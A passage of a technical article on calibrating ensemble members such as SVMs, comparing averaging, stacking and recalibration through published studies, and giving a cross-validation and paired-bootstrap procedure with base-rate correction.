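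Suppose a calibrated member gives 0.001 to half of 10,000 cases and 0.02 to the other half. The log-odds of the two groups differ by 3.0, but the probabilities differ by only 0.019, so a stack that takes probabilities as inputs needs a weight of about 159 to reproduce the difference in log-odds. A common default penalty adds half the squared weight to the total log loss. For a weight of 159 the penalty is about 12,600, while using the member lowers the total log loss by only 53. The fitted weight is therefore 0.9, and the stack gives the two groups probabilities of 0.0104 and 0.0106. With log-odds as inputs and the same penalty, the weight is 0.98 and the probabilities are 0.0011 and 0.0199, very close to the correct values.

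A stack with this fault gives nearly every case the base rate, and its validation loss is close to that of a constant forecast (0.058 in the example, where 0.053 is possible). The AUC does not reveal the problem, because even a tiny positive weight preserves the ranking of the cases. The size of the weight is not a reliable sign either, since 0.9 looks normal. A better test is to weaken the penalty and see whether the validation loss falls sharply. *Sex and age determination in European lobsters using AI-Enhanced bioacoustics* (2025) recommends choosing the penalty's strength by cross-validation, which works if the range of strengths includes very weak ones.

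### Distortions that are not linear in log-odds

A weight and a shift can only rescale and shift a member's log-odds, so they can't correct a curved relationship between those log-odds and the true ones. In the earlier SVM example with unequal spreads, the best sigmoid kept rising at the highest scores, where the true probability fell. A logistic stack that takes this SVM's score has the same fault unless another member offsets it.

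The weights don't reveal this, because they are the best ones for a straight line. It shows up as a drop in validation loss when one adds a squared term for the member or calibrates the member with a more flexible curve before stacking. A reliability diagram for the cases where that member is most confident can also show it.

Zhong and Kwok (2013), in *Accurate Probability Calibration for Multiple Classifiers*, extend isotonic regression to several classifiers instead of fitting a straight line. Classifiers rarely all agree on how to rank two cases, so Zhong and Kwok use a weighted vote. If classifiers with at least 80% of the weight score one case at least as high as another, the first case's probability must not be lower than the second's. They drop any constraints that contradict each other in a cycle. Their full method also penalises differences between the probabilities of cases with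 similar scores, which smooths the steps that isotonic regression produces.

They tested it on five data sets with two kinds of SVM, a random forest and boosted trees, using 1,000 cases for both tuning and calibration. They calibrated each classifier by isotonic regression before averaging. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Data set | Best single classifier | Plain average | Weighted average | Joint isotonic, smoothed |
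|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | 0.0288 | 0.0266 | 0.0257 | 0.0247 |
| covertype | 0.1596 | 0.1575 | 0.1572 | 0.1576 |
| real-sim | 0.0552 | 0.0571 | 0.0553 | 0.0534 |
| news20 | 0.0864 | 0.0917 | 0.0889 | 0.0850 |
| rcv1 | 0.0487 | 0.0435 | 0.0434 | 0.0427 |

On the text collections real-sim and news20, the plain average did worse than the best single classifier because the forest and the boosted trees were much weaker there than the SVMs. The joint method beat the best single classifier on all five data sets and the weighted average on four. When the classifiers were three similar linear models, the joint method gained at most 0.5% over averaging. Zhong and Kwok did not compare the joint method with a logistic stack, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from allowing curves and how much from calibrating jointly.

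Recalibrating a stack's output can correct distorted probabilities, but often there is nothing left to correct. *Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) reported an ECE of 0.032 for a logistic stack, and neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression lowered it. Both maps were fitted on small folds with few cases of the rarer classes. When Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated a logistic stack on the German credit data, its log loss rose from 0.52 to 0.63.

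The extra calibration step makes more sense when the second level is an average of several models. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) averages five second-level models and then applies Platt scaling. It fits the sigmoid to outputs for cases the second-level models were not trained on, for the same reason one fits an SVM's sigmoid to out-of-fold scores.

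### Members that change after the second level is trained

The weights suit the members that produced the out-of-fold outputs, but step 4 replaces those members with versions trained on more data. This creates the same small mismatch as Platt scaling with pooled scores.

Keeping the fold models and averaging their outputs for new cases avoids the retraining but creates another mismatch, because the second level was trained on the outputs of single models. *Leak-Free Cross-Validated Stacking with Per-Architecture Calibration for Sand-Boil Segmentation in Earthen Levees* (2026) examines this mismatch by comparing five folds with ten, and by training a second level on averaged outputs. Training on averaged outputs gives the second level exactly the same kind of input in training as in use, but it requires a complete inner cross-validation for each outer fold.

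Larger changes occur when someone later updates a member without refitting the second level. Suppose the stack has learned a weight of 0.09 for the overconfident B, and someone then calibrates B. Its log-odds shrink from ±4.60 to ±0.41, and the old weight shrinks them again to ±0.04, so B has almost no effect on the stack's output. The log loss rises from 0.547 to 0.560, close to A's 0.562. The log loss rises much further, to 1.63, if the stack learned a weight of 1 for a calibrated B and an overconfident version replaces it.

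The change can't be detected from the stored weights or the old out-of-fold loss, which stay the same. It can be detected from the loss on new labelled cases, and refitting the second level on those cases gives clearly different weights. Even without labels, it can be detected by comparing the spread of each member's log-odds on new cases with its spread in the out-of-fold table. In both examples, B's spread changes by a factor of 11. Adding a member also requires a new fit, as Minary and colleagues note, because the weights of the existing members depend on what the new one contributes.

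## Experiments that compare ensembles with single models

An ensemble can perform worse than its best member because some members are miscalibrated, because some are weak, or because they all make the same mistakes. Telling these causes apart requires scoring the same ensemble with raw and with calibrated members. Few studies do this, and the clearest one does not include an SVM in its ensemble.

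### Calibrating the members of one ensemble

Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model …*, trained neural networks to recognise 14 findings in chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. Five networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and a sixth, EVA-X-S, started from weights learned on about 520,000 chest X-rays. They fitted the calibration maps on 8,536 validation images and tested on 25,596 images from other patients.

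Most findings are rare, so the five ImageNet networks were trained with extra weight on positive cases. If 5% of images show a finding, counting each positive 19 times gives the two classes equal total weight. It also multiplies the predicted odds by 19, so an image that should get a probability of 0.05 gets 0.50. The plain mean of the five networks' predictions had an ECE of 0.397.

Seelaboyina and Khan then applied Platt scaling to each network, separately for each finding, and averaged the resulting log-odds instead of the probabilities. Together, these two changes reduced the ECE to 0.013 but barely affected the AUC averaged over the findings, which went from 0.814 to 0.813. The extra weight had pushed all five networks in the same direction, so correcting them hardly changed each network's influence on the average. Even with its very poor ECE, the plain mean had an AUC 0.0064 higher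 than that of its best member, DenseNet121.

Adding EVA-X-S to the mean is a harder test, because the members then differ in calibration. EVA-X-S was trained with ordinary log loss and had an ECE of 0.012 on its own. Suppose some evidence raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.20. In a network trained with the extra weight, the same evidence raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.83, which moves the mean about twice as far. With five such networks in the mean, EVA-X-S has about 8% of the influence instead of about 17%. If the difference in calibration were the main problem, Platt scaling should clearly improve this ensemble.

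| Model or ensemble | AUC |
|---|---|
| EVA-X-S alone | 0.828 |
| All six, raw probabilities averaged | 0.822 |
| All six, Platt-scaled, log-odds averaged | 0.823 |
| All six, trained with ordinary log loss, probabilities averaged | 0.826 |
| EVA-X-S and DenseNet121 only, Platt-scaled, log-odds averaged | 0.831 |

Platt scaling recovered only about 0.001 of the 0.006 that the raw mean had lost. Keeping only two networks and dropping the other four recovered all of it and slightly more. That pair was the best of 63 subsets on the validation data, and Seelaboyina and Khan did not test its advantage over EVA-X-S for significance. They did test a pair of the same two networks, both trained with ordinary log loss, and found a gain of 0.0013 with a 95% interval that included zero.

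The fourth row of the table supports the same conclusion. Each of those six networks had an ECE between 0.012 and 0.024, so miscalibration could do little harm, yet their mean did no better than EVA-X-S alone. The other five networks had AUCs of only 0.785 to 0.805. Weak members therefore explain most of the loss in this study. One network, ViT-B/16, had also failed when trained with the extra weight, reaching an AUC of only 0.705. Seelaboyina and Khan kept it in the ensembles because they had fixed the members in advance, so part of the rise from 0.823 to 0.826 may come from replacing it with a working version.

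Seelaboyina and Khan also tried two kinds of stacking. The full version fits a logistic regression for each finding to every network's probabilities for all 14 findings, so five networks give 70 inputs. Its AUC was 0.0015 to 0.0324 lower than that of calibrated averaging in all six analyses. The large drops occurred only with networks trained on ordinary log loss, whose probabilities had a median of about 0.01. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a penalty on the weights keeps a stack from using tiny probabilities. Seelaboyina and Khan suggest the same explanation but did not test it by using log-odds as inputs.

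The simpler version of stacking uses only the networks' probabilities for the finding in question. With the five ImageNet networks, it had an AUC of 0.818 and an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.813 and 0.013 for calibrated averaging. This difference was not tested for significance either, and the simpler version was not the best method on the validation data. Stacking could improve the ECE only slightly, because Platt scaling of the members had already removed nearly all the miscalibration.

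In *On the effect of calibration in classifier combination*, Bella Sanjuán, Ferri Ramírez and colleagues (2012) varied calibration more systematically. They calibrated before and after combining the classifiers and measured squared error and AUC on 30 data sets. They also ran the experiments with and without a classifier that guesses at random. Results were generally better without it, but the methods' relative performance was much the same.

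Their new calibration method, which can also fit curves that are not increasing, worked better for combining classifiers than methods limited to increasing curves. The earlier example shows how that can happen, since no increasing map could repair the mean of A and the overconfident B.

### Ensemble selection and stacking on genomics data

In *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues start with a library of thousands of models, trained with different methods and settings, and build an averaged ensemble by repeatedly adding the model that most improves its performance. In a common version, a model can be added more than once, so one chosen 3 times out of 20 gets a weight of 15%. The paper reports a benefit in tests on seven problems and ten performance measures. The method can optimize for any of these measures, including accuracy, log loss and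 AUC.

According to the blog post *The Everything Ensemble Edge*, Caruana and colleagues calibrated the models' margins with a sigmoid or isotonic regression. Because calibration was part of the procedure, the benefit of the ensemble does not show how much calibration contributed to it. SVMs rarely entered the ensembles, but a comment under the post warns that when a library contains several similar kinds of model, a good one can be left out because a close competitor happens to do slightly better on each problem.

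Whalen and Pandey (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Ensemble Classifiers*, used ensemble selection without calibrating the members first. They trained ten resampled versions of each of 27 types of classifier, including an SVM, for a pool of 270 classifiers. They used four problems about yeast genes. One was to predict which of 135,503 pairs of genes interact, and the other three were to predict which of 3,979 genes have a certain function. The table shows the AUC. "Best few" averages the classifiers that did best individually, and the stack is a logistic regression that takes one averaged output for each type.

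| Method | Interactions | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single type | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Mean of all | 0.763 | 0.669 | 0.732 | 0.773 |
| Mean of the best few | 0.792 | 0.684 | 0.734 | 0.779 |
| Ensemble selection | 0.802 | 0.686 | 0.741 | 0.785 |
| Stacking | 0.812 | 0.687 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

The mean of all the classifiers did worse than the best single type on three of the four problems. Whalen and Pandey attribute this to uncalibrated outputs on different scales, but the pool also contained some very weak classifiers. On the interaction problem, the AUCs of the 27 types ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Averaging only the ten best classifiers, without calibration, raised the AUC from 0.763 to 0.792.

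That improvement doesn't rule out miscalibration as a cause. The weaker types also tended to have worse Brier scores, so dropping them may have removed the worst-calibrated outputs too. The comparison also puts the mean at a disadvantage, because the "best single type" was picked using the test results, and in practice someone has to choose a model before seeing them. Whalen and Pandey found no clear difference between the mean and the best single type in their significance tests.

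They also use calibration to explain why stacking beat ensemble selection. A logistic regression can correct each member's scale, while ensemble selection can only change how often a member is included in the average. Their evidence comes from the interaction problem, where classifiers and ensembles with lower Brier scores generally had higher AUCs. The stack's Brier score was 0.083, about half that of ensemble selection or the best single classifiers.

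This is a correlation, and part of it is built into the measure, because the Brier score also rewards separating the classes.

They balanced the training data by discarding negatives, which inflates every member's probabilities. Averaging keeps that inflation, while a logistic regression can reduce it by changing its constant. As in the chest X-ray study, correcting a shift that all members share can greatly improve the probabilities while barely changing the ranking. The halved Brier score is therefore weak evidence about why the stack's AUC was higher.

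Even the stack's probabilities were poor. Only 7.4% of the gene pairs interact, and a constant forecast of 0.074 has a Brier score of 0.068 on data with that proportion, which is better than the stack's 0.083.

Stacking's AUC advantage over ensemble selection is also small. It was 0.010 on the interaction problem and between 0.001 and 0.003 on the others, and Whalen and Pandey found no significant difference between the two methods across the four data sets. In their example from the third function problem, stacking gave a neural network a weight of 0.09, while ensemble selection left that network out and gave a different type of model a weight of 0.05. They attribute this to stacking's ability to correct the neural network's calibration. But the two types had nearly the same average AUC, 0.706 and 0.713, so the difference in selection could also be due to chance. Calibrating all the members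 and running ensemble selection again would have tested the explanation directly.

### Averaging ranks instead of probabilities

If an average suffers because its members' probabilities differ in scale, replacing each member's probabilities with ranks should help, because stretching or squeezing the probabilities doesn't change their order. Pashchenko, Sokolovsky and Gavras (2017), in *Machine learning search for variable stars*, tried this on brightness measurements of 30,265 objects, of which 168 were known to vary. They measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of flagged objects that vary) and recall (the fraction of variable objects that the classifier flags).

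Pashchenko and colleagues tested six classifiers, four strong and two weak. A neural network had an F1 of 0.81, an SVM 0.80, boosted trees 0.79 and a random forest 0.77. Logistic regression and nearest neighbours both had 0.68. The table shows how combining the classifiers changed the F1 relative to the best single one.

| Combination | All six | Best four |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote on the predicted class | +0.007 | +0.004 |
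| Mean of ranks | −0.018 | +0.001 |

Stacking raised F1 by at most 0.007. The differences are small. A single classifier's F1 typically varied by about 0.01 depending on how the data were split into folds. For a classifier that finds 134 of the 168 variable objects and raises 34 false alarms, a loss of 0.018 means about three more misses and three more false alarms.

Overconfidence cannot explain the loss from averaging the ranks of all six classifiers, because using ranks removes overconfidence. Leaving out the two weak classifiers eliminated the loss, which suggests that they caused it. But voting with all six worked at least as well as voting with the best four, so the loss seems to have come from combining weak classifiers by averaging ranks.

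Averaging ranks also has a scale problem when positives are rare, because a single classifier can push an object far down the list. Suppose five classifiers rank an object first and the sixth ranks it 10,000th. Its average rank is about 1,668, far outside the top 168, even though the sixth classifier may have given almost the same tiny probability to thousands of objects. A nearest-neighbour classifier can easily produce such a rank. The one used here gives a probability of zero to every object with no variable object among its six nearest neighbours. If the ensemble averaged probabilities instead, one such zero would lower the mean by at most a sixth.

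The experiment therefore shows that an ensemble can perform worse than its best member even without overconfidence. It didn't test calibrated members, so it doesn't show how calibration would have affected the result.

Pashchenko and colleagues attribute the small gains from all their methods to correlated predictions. Pairwise correlations among the six classifiers ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and tuning them all on the same folds may have made them more alike. They also suspect a lack of calibration, since stacking gained most when it used only the predicted classes. They expect a larger training sample to help with both problems, partly because it would leave enough data to calibrate the classifiers.

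### When a mean of uncalibrated members wins

Large, Lines and Bagnall present the strongest contrary case in *A probabilistic classifier ensemble weighting scheme based on cross-validated accuracy estimates* (2019). Their method, CAWPE, averages the members' probabilities without calibrating them, and weights each member by its cross-validation accuracy raised to the fourth power. A member with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 0.66 and one with 80% gets 0.41, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

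This weighting gives some protection against a weak, overconfident member. In the earlier two-model example, A has 75% accuracy and B has 60%, so A gets 71% of the weight. When A gives 0.75 and B gives 0.01, the weighted mean is 0.535, just high enough for the ensemble to predict the same class as A. Accuracy returns to 75%, compared with 60% for the plain mean. The Brier score falls from 0.220 to 0.190, still slightly worse than the 0.1875 of A alone. The protection is limited because a member's weight depends on its accuracy, not on its confidence.

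Large and colleagues tested the weighted mean on 121 data sets, each split in half 30 times for training and testing. One version combined five simple classifiers, namely logistic regression, a decision tree, a linear SVM, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. They compared it with choosing whichever of the five had the best cross-validated accuracy on the training data. The weighted mean was significantly more accurate on 46 data sets and significantly less accurate on 18, with no significant difference on the other 57. It also had better average ranks for AUC and log loss. A second version with stronger members, including a quadratic SVM and three kinds of tree ensemble, gave similar results.

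The weighted mean's advantage came mostly from small data sets. It had the lower error rate on 68 of the 86 data sets with up to 1,000 training cases, 11 of the 23 with 1,001 to 5,000, and 2 of the 9 with more than 5,000, though the differences in that last group were tiny.

Choosing a single model is unreliable when data are scarce. An accuracy estimate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 cases, compared with about 0.6 points with 5,000, so in a small dataset one model may look best by chance. Averaging the models avoids having to choose one. This partly explains why CAWPE's results look more favourable to ensembles than Whalen and Pandey's, where the single model was chosen in hindsight.

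Large and colleagues also compared CAWPE with its individual members, using 200 random sets of five classifiers drawn from a pool of 22. CAWPE was significantly more accurate than the member with the best average rank in 143 of the sets, and it was never significantly less accurate. Each comparison covered all 121 data sets together, so CAWPE may still have been less accurate on some of them.

The simple version even performed about as well as an SVM whose settings Large and colleagues had chosen from 1,089 combinations. On the 117 data sets where the tuning finished, the ensemble had a slightly better average rank for error, but the difference was not significant.

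They then changed one part of the method at a time. Using probabilities was better than using votes at every level of weighting, and weighting by accuracy was better than equal weighting on every measure. For log loss, the average rank among six versions was 3.65 for the mean with equal weights and 2.17 for CAWPE. The probabilities therefore carried useful information even without calibration.

Large and colleagues showed that averaging often works without calibration when the members are few, about equally good and weighted by accuracy. They did not test calibrated members, so their results don't show that calibration is unnecessary. The results also give weaker support for averaging a strong model with much weaker ones, as in the chest X-ray study.

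### What each study measured

Whalen and Pandey, Pashchenko and colleagues, and Large and colleagues all included an SVM, but none of them scored the same ensemble with both raw and Platt-scaled members. Caruana and colleagues had SVMs in their library, but they calibrated the models as part of the procedure. In the experiment described earlier, Minary and colleagues compared calibrating three SVMs jointly with calibrating them separately. The case that Platt scaling an SVM improves an ensemble therefore rests on the theory of averaging and on experiments with other kinds of model.

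The studies also measured different things, and calibration affects some of these much more than others.

| Study | Members | Accuracy or F1 | AUC | Probability quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seelaboyina and Khan | Raw and calibrated | F1 | Yes, main measure | ECE |
| Bella Sanjuán and colleagues | Raw and calibrated | – | Yes | Squared error |
| Caruana and colleagues | Calibrated | Accuracy | Yes | Log loss |
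| Whalen and Pandey | Raw | – | Yes, main measure | Brier score, for one problem |
| Pashchenko and colleagues | Raw, or converted to ranks | F1, main measure | – | – |
| Large and colleagues | Raw | Accuracy, main measure | Yes | Log loss |

Calibrating the members of an ensemble can change its AUC by changing how much each member influences the combined prediction, but in the chest X-ray study the AUC changed by only about 0.001. The F1 score rose only from 0.337 to 0.342, partly because Seelaboyina and Khan used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each finding, which compensates for probabilities that are consistently too high. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, miscalibration can lower accuracy and F1 far more.

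The choice of measure can also reverse how methods rank. In the tests of CAWPE with simple members, stacking with linear regression ranked second of ten methods for error but eighth for log loss. The naive Bayes combiner ranked first for balanced error, which gives every class equal importance, and ninth for log loss. It multiplies the evidence from the members' predicted classes as if they were independent. When members make the same mistakes, this counts the same evidence several times, so the combined probability can be far too extreme even when the predicted class is right.

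## A procedure for calibrating, combining and checking

Suppose you have 5,000 labelled cases and want to add an SVM to an ensemble. With cross-validation, 4,000 of them are enough to train the members, calibrate them and fit the combination. You can use the other 1,000 to check whether the ensemble works and, if it doesn't, to help find the cause.

### Splitting 5,000 cases

1. Put 1,000 cases, chosen at random within each class, into a test set and leave them alone until step 6.
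2. Divide the other 4,000 into five folds of 800 with equal class proportions. Use the same folds for every member.
3. For each fold, train every member on the other 3,200 cases and score the 800. Every case now has an out-of-fold score from every member.
4. For each fold, fit each member's calibration map to the out-of-fold scores of the other four folds and apply it to the 800. The result is a table with 4,000 rows and one calibrated probability per member.
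5. Fit the weights, the recalibration map and the stack to the out-of-fold outputs. To compare designs, fit them on four folds and score the fifth. Then fit them once more on all 4,000 rows.
6. Train the final members on all 4,000 cases, and fit their final calibration maps to all the out-of-fold scores. Run the finished systems on the test set once.

This takes six fits per member, not counting the search for good settings. Labels can leak at every step.

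| Step | How labels can leak | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same patient or customer appears in the test set and in the other 4,000 cases | Keep all of a person's cases together |
| 2 | Similar cases from the same period fall into different folds | Leave out whole periods |
| 3 | You select features or tune settings on all 4,000 cases | Repeat the selection inside each set of 3,200 |
| 4 | The models behind the other folds' scores trained on the 800 cases | Use nested folds |
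| 5 | You judge a stack on the rows that you fitted it to | Score it on the left-out fold |
| 6 | You change the design after seeing the test results | Fix the design first, or find new test cases |

The leak at step 4 is easy to miss. You can remove it by running a second five-fold cross-validation inside each set of 3,200 cases and fitting the maps to those inner scores before scoring the other 800. This requires 31 fits per member instead of 6. The extra fitting is rarely worthwhile for a sigmoid, which has only two parameters, but it can matter for isotonic regression.

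If training is very slow, an alternative is to use separate cases for each step: 2,800 for training, 600 for the calibration maps, 600 for the weights and recalibration, and 1,000 for the test. Each member then needs only one fit, but on 2,800 cases instead of 4,000.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021), which combines flu forecasts, leaves out a whole season at a time when fitting the weights. Seelaboyina and Khan kept each patient's X-rays together and chose their main combining rule before scoring the test set. However, they used the same validation images to decide when to stop training each network and to fit the combining rules, which may have made the validation results slightly too good. Every system's AUC was 0.02 to 0.03 higher on the validation images than on the test images, though they did not establish why. A gap that large would hide most differences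 between ensembles, so comparing one system's validation score with another's test score would be misleading.

### Five systems on the same test cases

Score these five systems on the 1,000 test cases.

| System | How to build it |
|---|---|
| Best single model | Take the calibrated member with the lowest out-of-fold log loss |
| Raw mean | Average the members' original probabilities |
| Calibrated mean | Average the members' calibrated probabilities |
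| Recalibrated mean | Apply a sigmoid to the log-odds of the calibrated mean |
| Stack | Fit a logistic regression to the members' log-odds and the SVM's raw score |

Choosing the single model after seeing the test results gives it an unfair advantage, so it needs to be chosen beforehand. It also needs to be calibrated, or an ensemble may win only because it had a calibration step. An SVM doesn't output probabilities, so the raw mean has to use whatever conversion the current software applies, such as a sigmoid fitted to training scores.

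If the mean of the raw probabilities does worse than the best single model but the mean of the calibrated probabilities does better, the members probably differed in calibration and an overconfident one dominated the raw average. The next step is to check whether accuracy or AUC also improved. If only the Brier score and log loss improved, the members probably shared a distortion, such as probabilities that were all too high, and calibrating only the mean might have been enough.

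If the calibrated mean still loses but the recalibrated mean wins, as with the earlier models A and B, the members contain useful information and averaging has made the forecasts underconfident. The recalibrating sigmoid should then have a slope above 1. In the flu study, calibrating the members improved on the original ensemble, and recalibrating the ensemble improved on it more.

If the stack beats all three means, that suggests the members should have unequal weights. One may be much stronger than the rest, or several may repeat the same evidence. If the stack loses to the means, it often has too many members for the number of cases, or a penalty that prevents it from using small probabilities.

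If no combination beats the best single model, the other members are probably too weak or too similar to it, and removing some of them is more promising than trying another calibration method. No combination beat the best single network in the chest X-ray study, where the calibrated mean of six networks had a lower AUC, with a 95% interval of 0.0022 to 0.0084 for the loss.

The raw mean can also beat the calibrated mean when all the members are overconfident to a similar degree, because averaging offsets the overconfidence. The recalibrated mean should then do at least as well as the raw mean. If it doesn't, noisy calibration maps may be the cause.

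### A paired bootstrap for the difference

With 1,000 test cases, small differences can be due to chance. A paired bootstrap estimates how much:

1. For each test case, subtract one system's loss from the other's. The loss is the squared error for the Brier score, or minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class for log loss.
2. Draw 1,000 of these differences at random, with replacement, and average them.
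3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages form a 95% interval.

An interval that excludes zero is evidence of a real difference. AUC is not an average over cases, so its interval comes from resampling the cases and recomputing both systems' AUCs on each resample. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), which compares models of credit default, does this with 1,000 resamples and ensures that each contains both classes. If patients have several cases each, the resampling should draw patients instead of cases.

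The interval is roughly the average difference in loss plus or minus 1.96s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences across the n cases. The intervals below are those expected for models A and B with 1,000 cases. Positive values mean that the ensemble is worse than A alone.

| Ensemble compared with A | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | +0.033 ± 0.015 | +0.066 ± 0.035 |
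| Calibrated mean | +0.009 ± 0.007 | +0.021 ± 0.017 |
| Recalibrated mean | −0.006 ± 0.004 | −0.015 ± 0.011 |

A test of this size would almost always detect the harm done by the raw mean, but it would detect the benefit of the recalibrated mean only about four times in five. If each system were tested on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the interval for the recalibrated mean's Brier score would be ±0.019, more than four times as wide as with paired cases.

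Real intervals are similar in size. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on 965 questions before and after training it to forecast with each of five scoring rules. Training with one of the rules lowered the Brier score by 0.013, a change that was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. That implies a 95% interval of roughly ±0.010 to ±0.013. As a rule of thumb, the interval for a difference in Brier score is about ±0.01, or narrower if the systems make nearly the same forecasts.

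Rare positives make the comparison harder. If 2% of cases are positive, a test set of 1,000 has only about 20 positives. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino find in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* that, for rare events, it takes a few hundred cases to establish that a forecast has any skill. Log loss is also sensitive to single cases. A probability of 0.0001 for the true class gives a loss of 9.2, which adds 0.009 to the average over 1,000 cases.

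If four ensembles are each compared with the best single model and none really differs from it, the probability that at least one interval excludes zero can be as high as 20%. Deciding beforehand which comparison matters most, or correcting for the number of tests, reduces this risk. It also helps to decide what difference would be too small to matter. Seelaboyina and Khan set that limit at 0.005 for AUC.

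The bootstrap treats the trained models as fixed, so it does not measure how much the results would change if you trained them again. You can measure that by repeating the procedure with other random seeds. When Seelaboyina and Khan trained DenseNet121 three times, its AUC ranged from 0.805 to 0.809.

### Symptoms and remedies

Some faults are easier to see in the fitted parameters, or in one measure, than in the comparison of the five systems.

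| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The SVM gives many new cases 0.99 but is often wrong | Sigmoid fitted to training scores | Refit it to out-of-fold scores |
| The sigmoid's A is positive | Swapped labels, or folds with unequal class proportions | Check the labels and balance the folds |
| Log loss is very poor but the Brier score looks normal | A few probabilities near 0 or 1 that were wrong | Replace isotonic regression with a sigmoid or a Venn–Abers predictor |
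| The stack gives every case nearly the base rate | A penalty on the weights, with tiny probabilities as inputs | Use log-odds as inputs |
| The stack's weights change greatly between folds | Too few cases, or members that are nearly copies | Remove members or strengthen the penalty |
| Test loss is far above out-of-fold loss | A leak, or a different mix of cases | Check each step for leaks and compare class proportions |
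| The ensemble gets worse after a member is updated | Weights that suited the old member | Refit the second level |
| Forecasts for new cases are too high on average but the AUC is unchanged | Fewer positives in use than in training | Correct the base rate |

### When to skip calibration

Calibration has no effect on an average of ranks, because a strictly increasing map keeps the cases in the same order. It is also unnecessary for a vote on the predicted classes if the sign of the SVM's score is good enough for choosing its class. A logistic stack can take the SVM's raw score, so it doesn't need a separate sigmoid.

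With a tiny calibration set, Platt scaling can increase log loss by more than combining the members reduces it. Fitting its two parameters to 50 cases adds about 0.02 to the expected log loss on new cases, while the best combination of members A and B improves on A by only 0.015. A member that already outputs reasonable probabilities is then better left uncalibrated. An SVM's scores need some conversion before you can average them, so you can either pool its out-of-fold scores to get more calibration cases or use the SVM only in a vote.

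To check whether a member is already calibrated, fit a sigmoid to its out-of-fold log-odds, not to its probabilities. If the slope is close to 1, the shift is close to 0 and the log loss on left-out folds doesn't improve, keep the original probabilities.

### When the class proportions change

Suppose half of the 5,000 cases are positive, but only 10% of the cases you meet in use are. If the positives still look like the earlier positives and the negatives like the earlier negatives, only the prior odds in Bayes' rule change. With an old base rate π and a new one π′, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

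$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula. If the base rate of positives falls from 50% to 10%, the correction to the log-odds is log(0.1/0.9) − log(0.5/0.5) = −2.20, which divides the odds by 9. A probability of 0.9 has odds of 9, so the corrected odds are 1 and the corrected probability is 0.5.

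| Original probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected probability | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

For a single Platt-scaled SVM, the adjustment is to add 2.20 to B. With A = −2 and B initially 0, this lowers the probability for a score of 1 from 0.88 to 0.45.

An ensemble needs only one correction, applied to its final calibrated output. When A and B both favour the positive class, their combined odds are 4.5, and dividing by 9 gives a probability of 0.33. Correcting both members before adding their log-odds would divide the odds by 81 and give a probability of 0.05.

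The correction doesn't remove existing errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error stays the same size in log-odds but can grow or shrink in probability. If the model gives 0.90 where the true probability is 0.80, a correction that lowers 0.90 to 0.50 also lowers 0.80 to 0.31, so the error grows from 0.10 to 0.19.

The test scores also need adjusting, because half of the test cases are positive. When the losses of the corrected forecasts are averaged, each positive case should have a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each negative case a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

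If you don't know the new base rate, you can estimate it from unlabelled new cases with a method from *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker). The method starts with the old base rate as its estimate, corrects all the forecasts to match, takes their average as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. With model A and a true rate of 10%, the estimates fall from 0.50 to 0.40, 0.33, 0.28 and eventually 0.10.

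Saerens and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. When 10% of the new cases were positive, the method estimated 14.7% on average. Correcting the network's outputs with the estimated rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, and using the true rate gave 94.0%. Calling every case negative would have scored 90%, almost the same as the uncorrected network.

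*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) tested the same method on ten data sets with four kinds of classifier, none of them an SVM. When the class proportions changed, its average rank for calibration error among 16 methods was 5.71, compared with 9.75 for Platt scaling without a correction. But the method needs forecasts that were calibrated at the old base rate. With naive Bayes on one data set, its error was three times that of Platt scaling.

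The correction is also wrong when the cases themselves change, for example if a new clinic sees milder forms of a disease. In Moreo's tests with reviews from a different website, the method of Saerens and colleagues did worse than most alternatives. If you suspect such a change, you can label some of the new cases and refit the final calibration map to them.
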